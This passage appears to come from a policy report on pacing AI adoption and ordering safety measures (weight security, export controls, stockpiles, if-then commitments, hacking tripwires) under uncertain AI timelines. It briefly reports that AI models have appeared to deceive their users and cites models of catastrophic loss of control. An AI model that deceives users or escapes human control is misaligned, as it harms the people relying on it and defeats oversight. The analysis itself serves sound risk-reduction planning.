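*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that makes the economy grow faster but may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't stop using it. People learn about this risk simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the model, it is therefore best to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage.

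In the numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the technology makes the economy grow even faster, because a more capable technology is assumed to do more damage too.

Acemoglu and Lensman offer those figures as illustrations and stress how uncertain the inputs are. They also assume that society can control the pace of adoption. Dangerous capabilities have been spreading to open-weight models in months, so a plan that needs decades of control offers little help with them. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption might be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

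Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes that harm becomes visible only when people use the technology, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it. Under this assumption, people learn nothing by waiting without using it.

The table uses his equations to show how much of the economy should adopt the technology in the first period of an invented two-period case. Full adoption brings benefits of 10 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 40 per period.

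| Chance that it is harmful | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | Two thirds |
| 27% | None | All | 45% |
| 35% | None | All | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

If adoption is reversible, adopting a technology to learn about it can be worthwhile despite an expected loss at first, up to a 40% chance of harm. (One of the paper's printed formulas has a sign error and would give 67%.) If adoption is permanent, learning makes an optimist more cautious, but it can lead a mild pessimist to try the technology on a limited scale.

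Gans's argument applies better to offering access through an interface than to publishing a model's weights. Publishing the weights would also reveal how people misuse the model, but by then the developer could not withdraw it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both ways of learning. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and changes as information arrives. For example, a regulator might allow 10,000 users this month and 100,000 next month if nothing goes wrong.

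They prove that such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how much it cares about harm to others. The proof assumes that the company is at least as eager to proceed as society would be. If the company goes slower than the limit, it probably has a reason that society would share, so the regulator only needs to stop it from going too fast. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later, so the company can't gain by slowing down or speeding up to influence future rules.

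The model has one company, which can't evade the cap. If several companies competed, or if anyone could download the weights, a regulator would have much less control over the total. The regulator would also have to work out how fast it would proceed if it ran the technology itself, which would be hard for an agency with few experts.

Time can also help by letting people build protection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models loss of control when safety research reduces the danger of later AI systems. In one scenario, safety research has to cut the danger by a factor of about 57 to keep it below a set monthly limit. That takes at least 17.2 months if all computing power goes to safety, and development can last at most 30 months before a rival might catch up. If the research were only half as productive as assumed, it would take more than 34 months, and no policy could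 meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

Gan based the scenario on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A pause of a given length could therefore provide a lot of protection or very little.

### When waiting has no option value

Waiting has option value only if someone will learn something useful in the meantime. In the release example, the developer gets 0 from waiting without a test, compared with 4 from releasing now. Releasing now is also better if the test misses more than about 29% of dangerous models. Before delaying, a developer should be able to name the experiment or evidence that could change its mind.

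MichaelA notes that waiting may also help if the action itself will become safer or more beneficial. An adaptation buffer can work in this way. If defenders used the first period to reduce the possible loss from 80 to 20, releasing the model in the second period would be worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, even if nobody had learned whether it was dangerous.

For waiting to be worthwhile, the choice also has to remain open. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a thief takes the model, or that another developer publishes an equally dangerous one, during the first period. The harm may then happen even if the developer keeps its own model closed. The value of waiting falls from 8 to 8 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 80 = 4, which is no better than releasing now. Political opportunities can also close, such as the chance to require AI insurance before insurers exclude the risk.

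Finally, someone has to be able to act on what they learn. A company under pressure from competitors may release a model despite a bad test result, and an agency may discover a danger it has no legal power to stop. In the example, ignoring a warning does as much damage as missing it, so waiting is worse than releasing now if the developer would ignore more than about 29% of warnings. Before the test begins, the developer should therefore decide which results would stop the release and who has the authority to stop it.

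## Putting the measures in order when the dates are uncertain

A team that has decided to act now may still have to postpone some measures because it can't do everything at once. The order should depend on what each measure loses if delayed, and that loss changes with how soon the dangerous capability is likely to spread.

### How to order a list

1. Group the measures by what they compete for, which may be staff, money or political attention. Run measures from different groups in parallel.
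2. For each measure, estimate its value, its lead time, how much of that time it occupies the team, and the hazard rate of the event that matters to it.
3. Work out what each measure would lose by waiting for the others in its group.
4. Start with any order and swap neighbours whenever a swap reduces the total loss. For up to eight measures, a computer can simply check every order (there are 40,320).
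5. Repeat the calculation for earlier and later dates, and note which places change.

The first step often removes much of the problem. A laboratory's security engineers secure data centres and a health ministry's purchasing staff buy respirators, so nobody has to rank the two measures against each other. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney would also divide the work by arrival date. People at frontier developers and in key government jobs would concentrate on very early arrival and school pupils on later arrival, even if they all agreed on the odds.

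The second step separates lead time from the team's own time because the two can differ greatly. Officials may need only three months to order a stockpile that takes a factory three years to make, and they can do other work while they wait.

### Secure the weights or build the defence?

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one team can either secure a model's weights or build a defence. Securing the weights takes half a year and is worth 100 if the team finishes before a theft. The defence takes a year and is worth 20 for each year it protects people after the capability has spread. Theft of the weights and the spread of the capability by other routes are separate events, but for simplicity each has the same hazard rate, λ.

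If the team starts with the weights, it secures them after 0.5 years and finishes the defence after 1.5. If it starts with the defence, it finishes that after 1 year and the weights after 1.5. Putting the weights first therefore brings them forward by a year and delays the defence by half a year. Using the value curves for time-limited and lasting measures, this gives:

Gain = 100 × (e^(−0.5λ) − e^(−1.5λ))

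Cost = 20 × [0.5 − (e^(−λ) − e^(−1.5λ))/λ]

The bracketed term in the second formula is the half-year delay minus the part likely to pass before the capability has spread, when nobody needs the defence yet.

| Hazard rate a year | Average wait | Chance of securing the weights in time if they come first | Gain from weights first | Cost in delayed defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 95% | 9 | 1 |
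| 0.5 | 2 years | 78% | 31 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 year | 61% | 38 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 months | 37% | 32 | 9 |
| 4.6 | 2.6 months | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 months | 5% | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 1 month | 0.2% | 0.2 | 10 |

At a rate of 1, the team should secure the weights first, because it gains 38 and loses 7 by doing so. The better order changes at a rate of about 4.6, so at a rate of 6 the team should build the defence first.

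The gain from securing the weights first peaks when λ is ln 3, or about 1.1. The order matters little when theft is unlikely for years, because the team will probably secure the weights in time either way. It also matters little when theft is likely within weeks, because the team will probably be too late either way, so a deadline raises a measure's priority only while there is a fair chance of meeting it.

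Hospitals face a similar problem after a disaster, when patients get worse as they wait for surgery. *Myopic Policies for Non-Preemptive Scheduling of Jobs with Decaying Value* (Master, Chan and Bambos, 2016) compares three simple rules, because the best schedule is generally too hard to compute. The rules pick the job with the largest expected reward, the largest reward per unit of time, or the nearest deadline. In the simulations, reward per unit of time was the most robust rule. The nearest-deadline rule did well in a few situations but poorly when those situations changed slightly. Under that rule, surgeons can end up operating on a patient who can no longer be saved while others get worse.

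### When the rate itself is uncertain

A planner rarely knows whether the rate is 1 or 6. If the two are equally likely, starting with the weights gains about 22 on average and loses about 9, so the weights still come first. This is because putting them first is better by 31 if the rate is 1 and worse by only 5 if it is 6. The team should build the defence first only if it is at least 86% sure of the faster rate.

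Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends the same kind of weighting. It multiplies the probability of each arrival date by a strategy's leverage, which is the difference the strategy would make if that date were right. In the example, weight security has little leverage in the faster case because the team can rarely finish in time.

The team should calculate the gains and costs for each rate and then average the results, instead of averaging the rates. Suppose the faster rate has an 80% chance. The average rate is then 5, and using that average puts the defence first, by 10 to 8, while calculating each case separately puts the weights first, by about 12 to 9. Averaging the rates obscures the 20% chance that the team has about a year, which is when its choice matters most.

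### Smith's rule

Engineers who plan factory work have long used a simpler version of this reasoning. Each job costs a certain amount for every month it remains unfinished. Smith's rule is to divide that monthly cost by the number of months the job takes and do the jobs with the highest ratios first. Suppose one job costs 6 a month and takes three months, while another costs 8 a month and takes eight. The short job has a ratio of 2 and the longer one a ratio of 1, so the short job goes first, even though the longer one costs more for each month of delay. The total cost is 106 in that order and 130 in the reverse order.

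*Elements of Scheduling* (2020) proves the rule by swapping neighbouring jobs. A swap changes only those two jobs' completion times, so swapping a pair that is in the wrong order always reduces the total cost. When durations are random, a single team can still apply the rule by using expected durations, according to a result by Rothkopf cited in *Generalizing the Kawaguchi-Kyan bound to stochastic parallel machine scheduling* (2018).

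Smith's rule fits lasting measures well once a capability has spread, because each month without protection then costs about the same. It doesn't fit time-limited measures so well, since their expected value decays. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends the rule to several kinds of changing cost, including discounted ones. When several time-limited measures share a hazard rate λ, the same swap argument gives each of them the score:

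V / (e^(λp) − 1)

Here V is the measure's value and p is the number of years the team needs. When λ is small, the score gives the same order as V/p. When λ is large, it favours quick measures much more strongly. At λ = 1, a one-year measure worth 300 scores 175 and a half-year measure worth 100 scores 154. At λ = 3, the scores are 16 and 29, so the half-year measure ranks first. No score this simple exists for a list that mixes time-limited and lasting measures, so the procedure compares whole orders instead.

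### Whether effort is worth more early or late

The calculations so far assume that a measure is equally good whenever the team does it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gives a reason to doubt this, which he calls nearsightedness. People who work on a distant threat may choose the wrong problem, or solve it with worse tools than they will have later. Ord thought that specific research done that early might be worth less than a tenth of the same work done closer to the danger.

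Ord also gives four reasons to work early. Correcting a mistaken course sooner saves more effort, and people who improve their skills early have longer to use them. Recruiting people or investing money makes more work possible later. Some work also has serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before it, as with the floors of a skyscraper. He concludes that general preparation should mostly come early and specialised work later, with enough time left for its stages. When he wrote, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, so the later period he had in mind may already have begun.

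Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds a reason to give early arrival extra weight. Only people working now can prepare for an early danger, while many more will have time to work on a late one. If each extra unit of work helps less than the last, a unit aimed at the neglected early case does more good. To compare the two, he multiplies three ratios:

- how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival;
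- how relevant today's work would be to each;
- how much work the late case will eventually receive compared with the early one.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counting the next 20 years as early and the 50 after that as late. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though early arrival was much less likely. In a second model, work done today attracts more work later, which favours the late case. This model multiplies the 0.22 by the ratio of past work on the two problems, which had a median of 3. The result is 0.66, so work on the late case was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and warned that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could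 reverse the answer.

Cotton-Barratt's first model seems to contradict the example of the weights and the defence, in which the slower case dominates, because the two differ in how work turns into protection. He assumes that every extra hour of work adds some protection and that the first hours add the most. In the example, the team gets nothing from weight security until it is finished. The possibility of early arrival therefore deserves extra weight when judging work that helps in small pieces, such as repairing software flaws one at a time, and less weight when judging projects that can't be ready in time.

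Slow projects can still be worth doing. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A project that takes five years, such as writing a book and waiting for it to have an effect, would then keep about 80% of its expected value. If the chance were 50%, the project would keep only half its value and would need to be twice as good as an immediate alternative to match it. Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time once AI is considered.

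Ord also thinks the right amount of hedging depends on who is planning. In an interview with Wiblin, he says governments still give too little attention to early arrival, but he rejects blanket advice to work only on quick projects. Specialists in AI safety may already be focusing too much on early arrival.

### Spending safety compute early

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to test whether effort should come early when the period is months instead of decades. The modeled laboratory takes 18 months to go from automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts. It starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In the model, safety research builds knowledge that reduces every later danger. At these starting shares, the modeled chance of a catastrophic loss of control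 is 75%.

Gan then lets the laboratory take some computing from customers, up to a fixed total loss of about two months of service. If the laboratory raises the safety share to a steady 14.8%, the risk falls to 58%. If it instead devotes 26% to safety until it is 30% of the way to the final capability level, and then returns to 5%, the risk falls to 52%. A more gradual schedule that starts with over a third for safety lowers the risk to 51%, with the same total loss of service as the other two.

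Early spending does better partly because knowledge gained in the first month protects against the danger in every later month. It also takes less away from customers, since the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models at the start. Nearsightedness could reverse this result only if safety work became more than about three times as productive over the 18 months. Ord's tenfold difference would make a reversal possible if it applied over so short a period.

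The 75% is another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, but the advice doesn't depend on it. If the risk starts at 25%, early spending reduces it to 14%. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, an earlier Center on Long-Term Risk paper that models spending money rather than computing power, also concludes that funders should probably spend more now.

### Ten measures and three arrival dates

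The ten common measures listed earlier need at least two queues because developers and governments use different staff. Every time-limited measure here is worth 100 and every lasting one 20 a year, as in the first example, to show the effect of timing alone. The three arrival dates correspond to average waits of two months, one year and five years, or hazard rates of 6, 1 and 0.2 a year.

A developer might plan three measures: a review of hazardous research before publication (one month), closed-model safeguards (three months) and weight security (six months). All three are time-limited, so if they are equally valuable, the shortest should come first whatever the date. Weight security should come before the safeguards only if it is worth at least 2.1 times as much when the average wait before dangerous capabilities spread is five years, 2.3 times when it is one year, and 5.5 times when it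 is two months. A developer whose model would be far more dangerous if stolen than if weakly filtered may well think that weight security meets the first two thresholds.

The other seven measures go to a single government office, which combines liability and insurance in one bill. The last three columns give the order with the smallest total loss.

| Measure | Office's own time | Further wait | Average wait of 2 months | 1 year | 5 years |
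|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a gap in chip export controls | 3 months | None | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Protective stockpiles | 3 months | 33 months | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Software patching programme | 3 months | None | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| Compulsory DNA screening | 6 months | 18 months | 4th | 5th | 5th |
| Liability and insurance law | 12 months | 6 months | 5th | 6th | 6th |
| Compute threshold | 6 months | None | 6th | 2nd | 3rd |

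Only the compute threshold moves relative to the others. It comes last when the capability will probably spread before the rule takes effect, second when speed makes the most difference, and third when the office has years. The stockpile comes early at every date because ordering it takes only three months of the office's time, and the office can do other work while the factory fills the order.

Some of these positions in the order are much more secure than others. Liability stays behind DNA screening unless it is worth at least twice as much for each year of protection. But at an average wait of two months, stockpiles are ahead of patching by only 3%, so a small change in either estimate would reverse them. The export control is also only narrowly first at that average wait, because putting it first gains about 22 while the four defences lose about 20. At hazard rates above about 6.5, it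 should go behind them.

The distant date also raises the risk that export controls backfire. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord warns that by 2035 they may have done so by giving China 13 years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry. Epoch AI's production figures make that unlikely before 2030 but are weaker evidence about later years. If the risk of backfiring halved the value of export controls at the five-year date, stockpiles would be as valuable as the controls.

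### Delay and defence together

One objection to any such ranking is that it treats the measures as separate, although some are worth more together. Restrictions that delay a capability are the main example, since their value depends on how people use the extra time.

Suppose a capability will spread in five months, and that from then until a defence is ready, the hazard rate of a catastrophic attack is 0.5 a year. The defence would be ready 12 months from now. The table gives the chance of an attack within five years.

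| | No delay | Six months' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the defence | 90% | 87% |
| Someone builds the defence | 25% | 4% |

The delay reduces the risk by 3 percentage points alone and by 21 when someone is building the defence. Together, the two measures reduce it by 86 points, about 18 more than the sum of their separate effects. A planner who scored them separately would underrate the combination, so measures that depend on each other should go into the list as a package. Similarly, the value of 100 for export controls in the government's queue is too high if nobody orders the stockpiles.

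In Gan's model, slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also leaves the laboratory exposed for longer at each dangerous level of capability. If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as the scenario assumes, slowing capability research adds more risk than it removes.

Restrictions can also strengthen each other. In the earlier example of three routes to a capability, preventing theft alone lengthened the average wait by only about one month. It would add nearly three months if publication were already blocked, because fewer other routes would remain. A government that can't restrict the other routes should expect less from better security.

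### How much the invented numbers matter

The procedure doesn't need exact values, so it can still be used if, as a critic could fairly say, nobody knows whether weight security is worth 100 or 40. In the first example, the team only has to decide whether it is at least 86% sure that the average wait is two months rather than a year. People may be able to agree on that even if they would never agree on a hazard rate.

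Errors in estimating how long jobs take do limited damage. In *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times*, Ayalon and Cohen (2026) consider a single team that can't interrupt a job once it has begun. They prove that if each job takes between its estimated time and α times that estimate, Smith's rule leads to a total weighted delay at most √α times the lowest possible, and that no other fixed rule has a better guarantee. When estimates can be wrong in both directions, α is the largest factor of overestimation multiplied by the largest factor of underestimation. For example, if jobs take anywhere from half to double the estimated time, α is 4, so the total weighted delay is at most twice the lowest possible.

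That proof assumes the loss from delay is known, so it doesn't cover errors in estimating a measure's value or the hazard rate. Gan tested 13 assumptions about another unknown, how well safety research works. In the ten where safety research doesn't also speed up capabilities, a fixed plan chosen in advance came within 0.3 percentage points of the best comparable plan. In the other three, the loss from not knowing how well the research works was much larger.

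Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated that the late case would eventually receive anywhere from 1.4 to 30 times as much work as the early one, a range wide enough to change which case deserved more effort. When one number can reverse the order, a planner should spend a few days improving that estimate and leave the other estimates as they are. If two measures are nearly tied, it is better to choose one and start, since the difference between them is small and arguing about it delays both.

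### Measures worth taking at any date

Some measures are worth taking whether the capability spreads next month or in ten years. The sooner it spreads, the less a time-limited measure is worth and the more a lasting one is worth. A measure that is worthwhile at both the earliest and the latest plausible date is therefore worthwhile at every date in between. Cheap offline backups are worthwhile at both dates, and so are records of how developers train and test their models.

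The test helps people who disagree about dates act together. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, according to many different views, and then for the most neglected of these. The government capacity that Bullock wants built early is one example, because officials could use it to respond to unforeseen developments.

But a measure that is never a mistake may still be a poor choice to do first. In the example with even odds, putting the weights first is better by 31 in one case and worse by 5 in the other, an average gain of 13. A safe project that gained 5 in both cases would achieve less than half as much on average. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing the plan that minimises regret, instead of the one with the most impact, as a common planning mistake.

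Hiring is a good candidate to start early because new staff can help with almost any measure, but it has to be quick. Suppose the team in the example could double its speed by recruiting for three months first. It would still secure the weights after half a year, and it would finish the defence six months sooner. If recruiting took six months, the team would secure the weights three months late and finish the defence only three months sooner. At a hazard rate of 1, it would lose 13 from the delay and gain only 4 from the earlier defence, so it should secure the weights before it recruits.

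## Revising the order as dates and evidence change

The best order depends on when a capability is likely to spread, and estimates of that date can change within weeks. A team will finish very little if it reorders its work after every announcement, but without any revisions it may spend a year securing a model whose capabilities somebody has already matched. The team can avoid both mistakes by deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan and who would change it.

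### Indicators and triggers

An indicator is something a planner measures regularly, such as how often open-weight models succeed at a hacking test. A trigger is a reading that changes the plan. An indicator is worth tracking only if some plausible reading would change what someone does.

In the earlier choice between securing weights and building a defence, the team thought an average wait of two months was as likely as one of a year. Starting with the weights was right unless the team was at least 86% sure of the shorter wait. To move from 50% to 86%, the team would need evidence about six times as likely to appear if the wait is short as if it is long. A test result only twice as likely would raise its confidence in the shorter wait to 67%, so the team should keep working on the weights.

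An indicator also has to give a reading early enough to leave time to put the measure in place. Large attacks are poor indicators because they are rare, and the first one may come when it is too late to prepare.

For each trigger, the plan should name who measures it, who decides, and what happens if nobody decides by a deadline. Whoever measures the trigger shouldn't have to pay for the response.

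### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a planning method for people who can't predict the conditions they will face. Planners first work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its goal, called its adaptation tipping point. They then use several scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arise, and call this date the action's "sell-by date". Finally, they draw a map, similar to a metro map, that shows which actions they could switch to next.

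Haasnoot and colleagues tested the method on water management in the Dutch Rhine Delta. The goal was to prevent floods for a century and to have water shortages no more than about once in ten years. They estimated that the current plan would work for about 30 years and that improvements would add about 10. They also found that some choices rule out others. For example, if the government used bigger pumps to keep a large lake at its present level, it could no longer raise the level to store extra fresh water.

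Publishing a model's weights rules out every later plan that relies on controlling access to that model. A closed model's safeguards lose much of their usefulness once an open-weight model matches its capabilities, whether that takes four months or two years.

Once a plan is running, a trigger can lead to four kinds of response:

- A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, for example by retesting a model after a surprising score.
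- A corrective action adjusts the plan. In the government queue described earlier, the compute threshold would move from second place to last if the average wait fell from a year to two months.
- A capitalising action takes advantage of good news, such as a cheaper way to translate old software into a safer language.
- A reassessment reopens the whole plan because an assumption it depended on has failed.

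The Rhine study was only a first, simplified test. Water planning is also easier than AI safety planning in one respect, because nobody can keep the sea level secret, while AI developers control many of the measurements that would trigger rules against them.

### If-then commitments

The best-known triggers in AI policy are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes their form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. Capability X is called a tripwire.

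In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model whose advice would give someone without relevant expertise a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The developer must then ensure that determined users can't get such advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the model's weights. If it can't, it shouldn't deploy the model or even store it. Because tests are imprecise, the commitment can take effect when a model seems close to the tripwire.

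People can agree to such a commitment even if they disagree about when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon also expect the protections soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than testing.

The commitments have proved hard to keep. GovAI reports that Karnofsky led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's implied promise to pause. One reason given was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would require very costly protections or even a pause. The rewrite also removed references to hacking, which the old policy had listed as a capability under assessment. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it because of its hacking ability. A careful company can evidently act without a written trigger, but outsiders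 can't rely on that. Independent testers and legal enforcement would make the commitments more dependable.

The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should act as if they had made such commitments in 2020. Since then, AI models have done, or nearly done, things that people in 2020 might have chosen as reasons to stop, such as appearing to deceive their users. Some of those triggers might have been badly chosen, and Karnofsky expects many of today's tests to look ill-conceived after a year or two. Revising a trigger is therefore reasonable, but people should do it on a fixed review date, explain why in writing, and finish before any model gets close to the trigger.

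### A worked trigger for hacking

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes two tripwires for hacking: the ability to raise a moderately resourced state's hacking operations to the level of the best intelligence services, and the ability to greatly speed up the discovery of valuable new flaws or ways to exploit them. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which relied largely on two hacking tools, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. Karnofsky still considers the case for burdensome precautions weaker for hacking than for biological weapons, partly because defenders can use the same abilities.

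Suppose a government office helps hospitals and water companies defend themselves. It could use The Last Ones, the simulated network on which AISI tests models, with thresholds like these, chosen for illustration:

| Reading | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model completes the attack in 5 of 10 runs | Director, within two weeks | Hire repair teams and patch the most exposed systems, since an open-weight model may follow in four months |
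| An open-weight model completes it once in 10 runs | Director, within one week | Repeat the test, warn operators and check their backups |
| An open-weight model completes it in 3 of 10 runs | Minister, within three days | Set emergency patching deadlines and disconnect equipment that nobody can patch |

In July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, so the office would already have reached the second reading.

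With ten runs, the result depends a lot on chance. The next table shows how often each open-weight trigger would go off, depending on the model's true success rate.

| True success rate | At least 1 success in 10 | At least 3 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% |

The office should attach cheap responses to the sensitive trigger and expensive ones to the stricter trigger. It can also run the test more often. AISI estimated a cost of $46 a run for GLM-5.2, so another 50 runs would cost $2,300. Even a 10% success rate is dangerous if attackers can keep trying, because 20 independent attempts would give them an 88% chance of at least one success.

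A simulated network is only a substitute for a real one. Karnofsky recommends preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. For hacking, specialists like those in a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to attack consenting organisations. If the office arranged such a test in advance, it could run it before taking its most expensive steps.

### How far forecasts moved in 2026

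Planners also need estimates for capabilities that no model has yet, and those estimates have been unstable. According to another LessWrong post, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a leading company would value above all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

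Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised the group's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

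The main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. METR's range was 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so a better measurement could change the forecast again. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

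A much larger panel expected a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

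Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The AI Futures Project gives a higher chance before 2028 of more skilled AI, better than top experts at virtually all tasks. The different definitions therefore explain little of the gap, although the panel's question also required commercial availability, a limited cost and general agreement.

Some of the gap may exist because the panel answered before the autumn's rapid progress. Its short-term forecasts already looked slow. Experts expected AI to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. METR measured Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

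### When forecasters disagree by decades

Averaging the dates is a mistake, just as averaging hazard rates is. A plan built for about 2038, halfway between 2027 and 2050, would be too late if the 2027 group is right and unnecessarily hurried if the 2050 group is.

A planner should first check whether the disagreement matters. Dangerous hacking abilities already exist, and measured lags between closed and open-weight models are a better guide to their spread than either group's dates, which were not forecasts of that spread. The long-range dates matter more for slow projects aimed at future systems, such as data centres that can keep out the most capable states.

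The earlier test for acting now still applies to those projects. If the planner gives the early view a 30% chance, starting now is worthwhile when the expected harm from delay, if that view is right, is more than 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) the cost.

The planner can then look for near-term events that the two groups predict differently. Suppose superhuman AI researchers have a 70% chance of appearing by the end of 2027 on the early view and a 5% chance on the late one. The planner's confidence in the early view should rise from 30% to 86% if they appear by then and fall to 12% if they don't. Waiting for that result would leave little time to respond, so the planner should also follow earlier signs, such as METR's next estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

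### Policies prepared in advance

Even a well-chosen trigger achieves little if the response then takes years. Recent laws and proposals show how much the delay can vary:

| Requirement | Time before it starts |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act: emergency orders to halt a model | Almost none after enactment |
| SAFE AI Act: most other measures | 18 months after enactment |
| New York's RAISE Act: safety frameworks and incident reports | About a year, from signature in December 2025 to 1 January 2027 |
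| Illinois law: annual independent audits | At least 17 months, from signature in July 2026 to 2028 |
| White House deadline for developers to hire outside safety auditors | Weeks |

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. That is later than the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers to arrive, but about two decades before the panel's median date for its own milestone. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. They also report the White House deadline of 31 December 2026. An executive order can take effect faster than a statute, but the next administration can withdraw it just as quickly.

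A government can do much of the slow work before it knows whether it will need the result. It can draft rules, pass a law that allows their use under stated conditions, sign contracts that it can activate later, and practise. The following times, which are invented, are for an order requiring hospitals and water companies to install urgent repairs:

| Step | Starting from nothing | Prepared in advance |
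|---|---|---|
| Getting legal authority | 12 months | Already in law |
| Writing the rule | 6 months | 1 week to update a draft |
| Hiring contractors | 4 months | 1 week under a standing contract |
| Training staff | 2 months | Done in regular drills |
| Total, if each step follows the last | 24 months | 2 weeks |

If the capability has a hazard rate of 1 a year, it has an 86% chance of spreading within 24 months and a 4% chance within two weeks. A shorter lead time also lets the government set a later trigger and wait for better evidence, which is part of the case for what Winter and Bullock call radical optionality.

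Drafts and contracts go out of date, so somebody has to review them. Drills reveal practical problems, such as a repair that stops a hospital scanner from working or a contractor who has promised the same staff to three agencies.

### Retiring expired measures

A measure has expired when removing it would no longer help the people it was meant to stop. It can expire for one task before another. When GLM-5.3 came out, it matched Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at building attacks, so a developer might have relaxed its safeguards on finding flaws and kept those on building attacks.

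The decision to stop paying should depend on future costs and benefits, whatever the measure has cost so far. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million a year, including business lost by refusing legitimate customers, and prevented $100 million of expected harm a year before an open-weight model caught up. If they still prevent 30% of that harm, because many casual users don't switch, they are worth keeping. If they prevent only 10%, they aren't. Parts of an expired measure may still be useful:

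| Measure | Sign that it has expired | What to salvage |
|---|---|---|
| Security for one model's weights | A copy is loose, or anyone can download an equally dangerous model | Staff, buildings and access rules for later models |
| Safeguards against one harmful task | An open-weight model does the task as well and as cheaply | Classifiers and account monitoring for other tasks |
| Compute threshold | Developers train dangerous models below it | The reporting system, with a lower number or tests of capability |
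| Export controls aimed at a fixed capability | Buyers already have enough chips for it | Sales records, and limits on larger training runs |
| Withheld research | Somebody else publishes the method | Procedures for vetting people, ready for the next finding |

If restarting a measure would be slow, it may be better to keep a small trained team than to close it completely.

### How revision goes wrong

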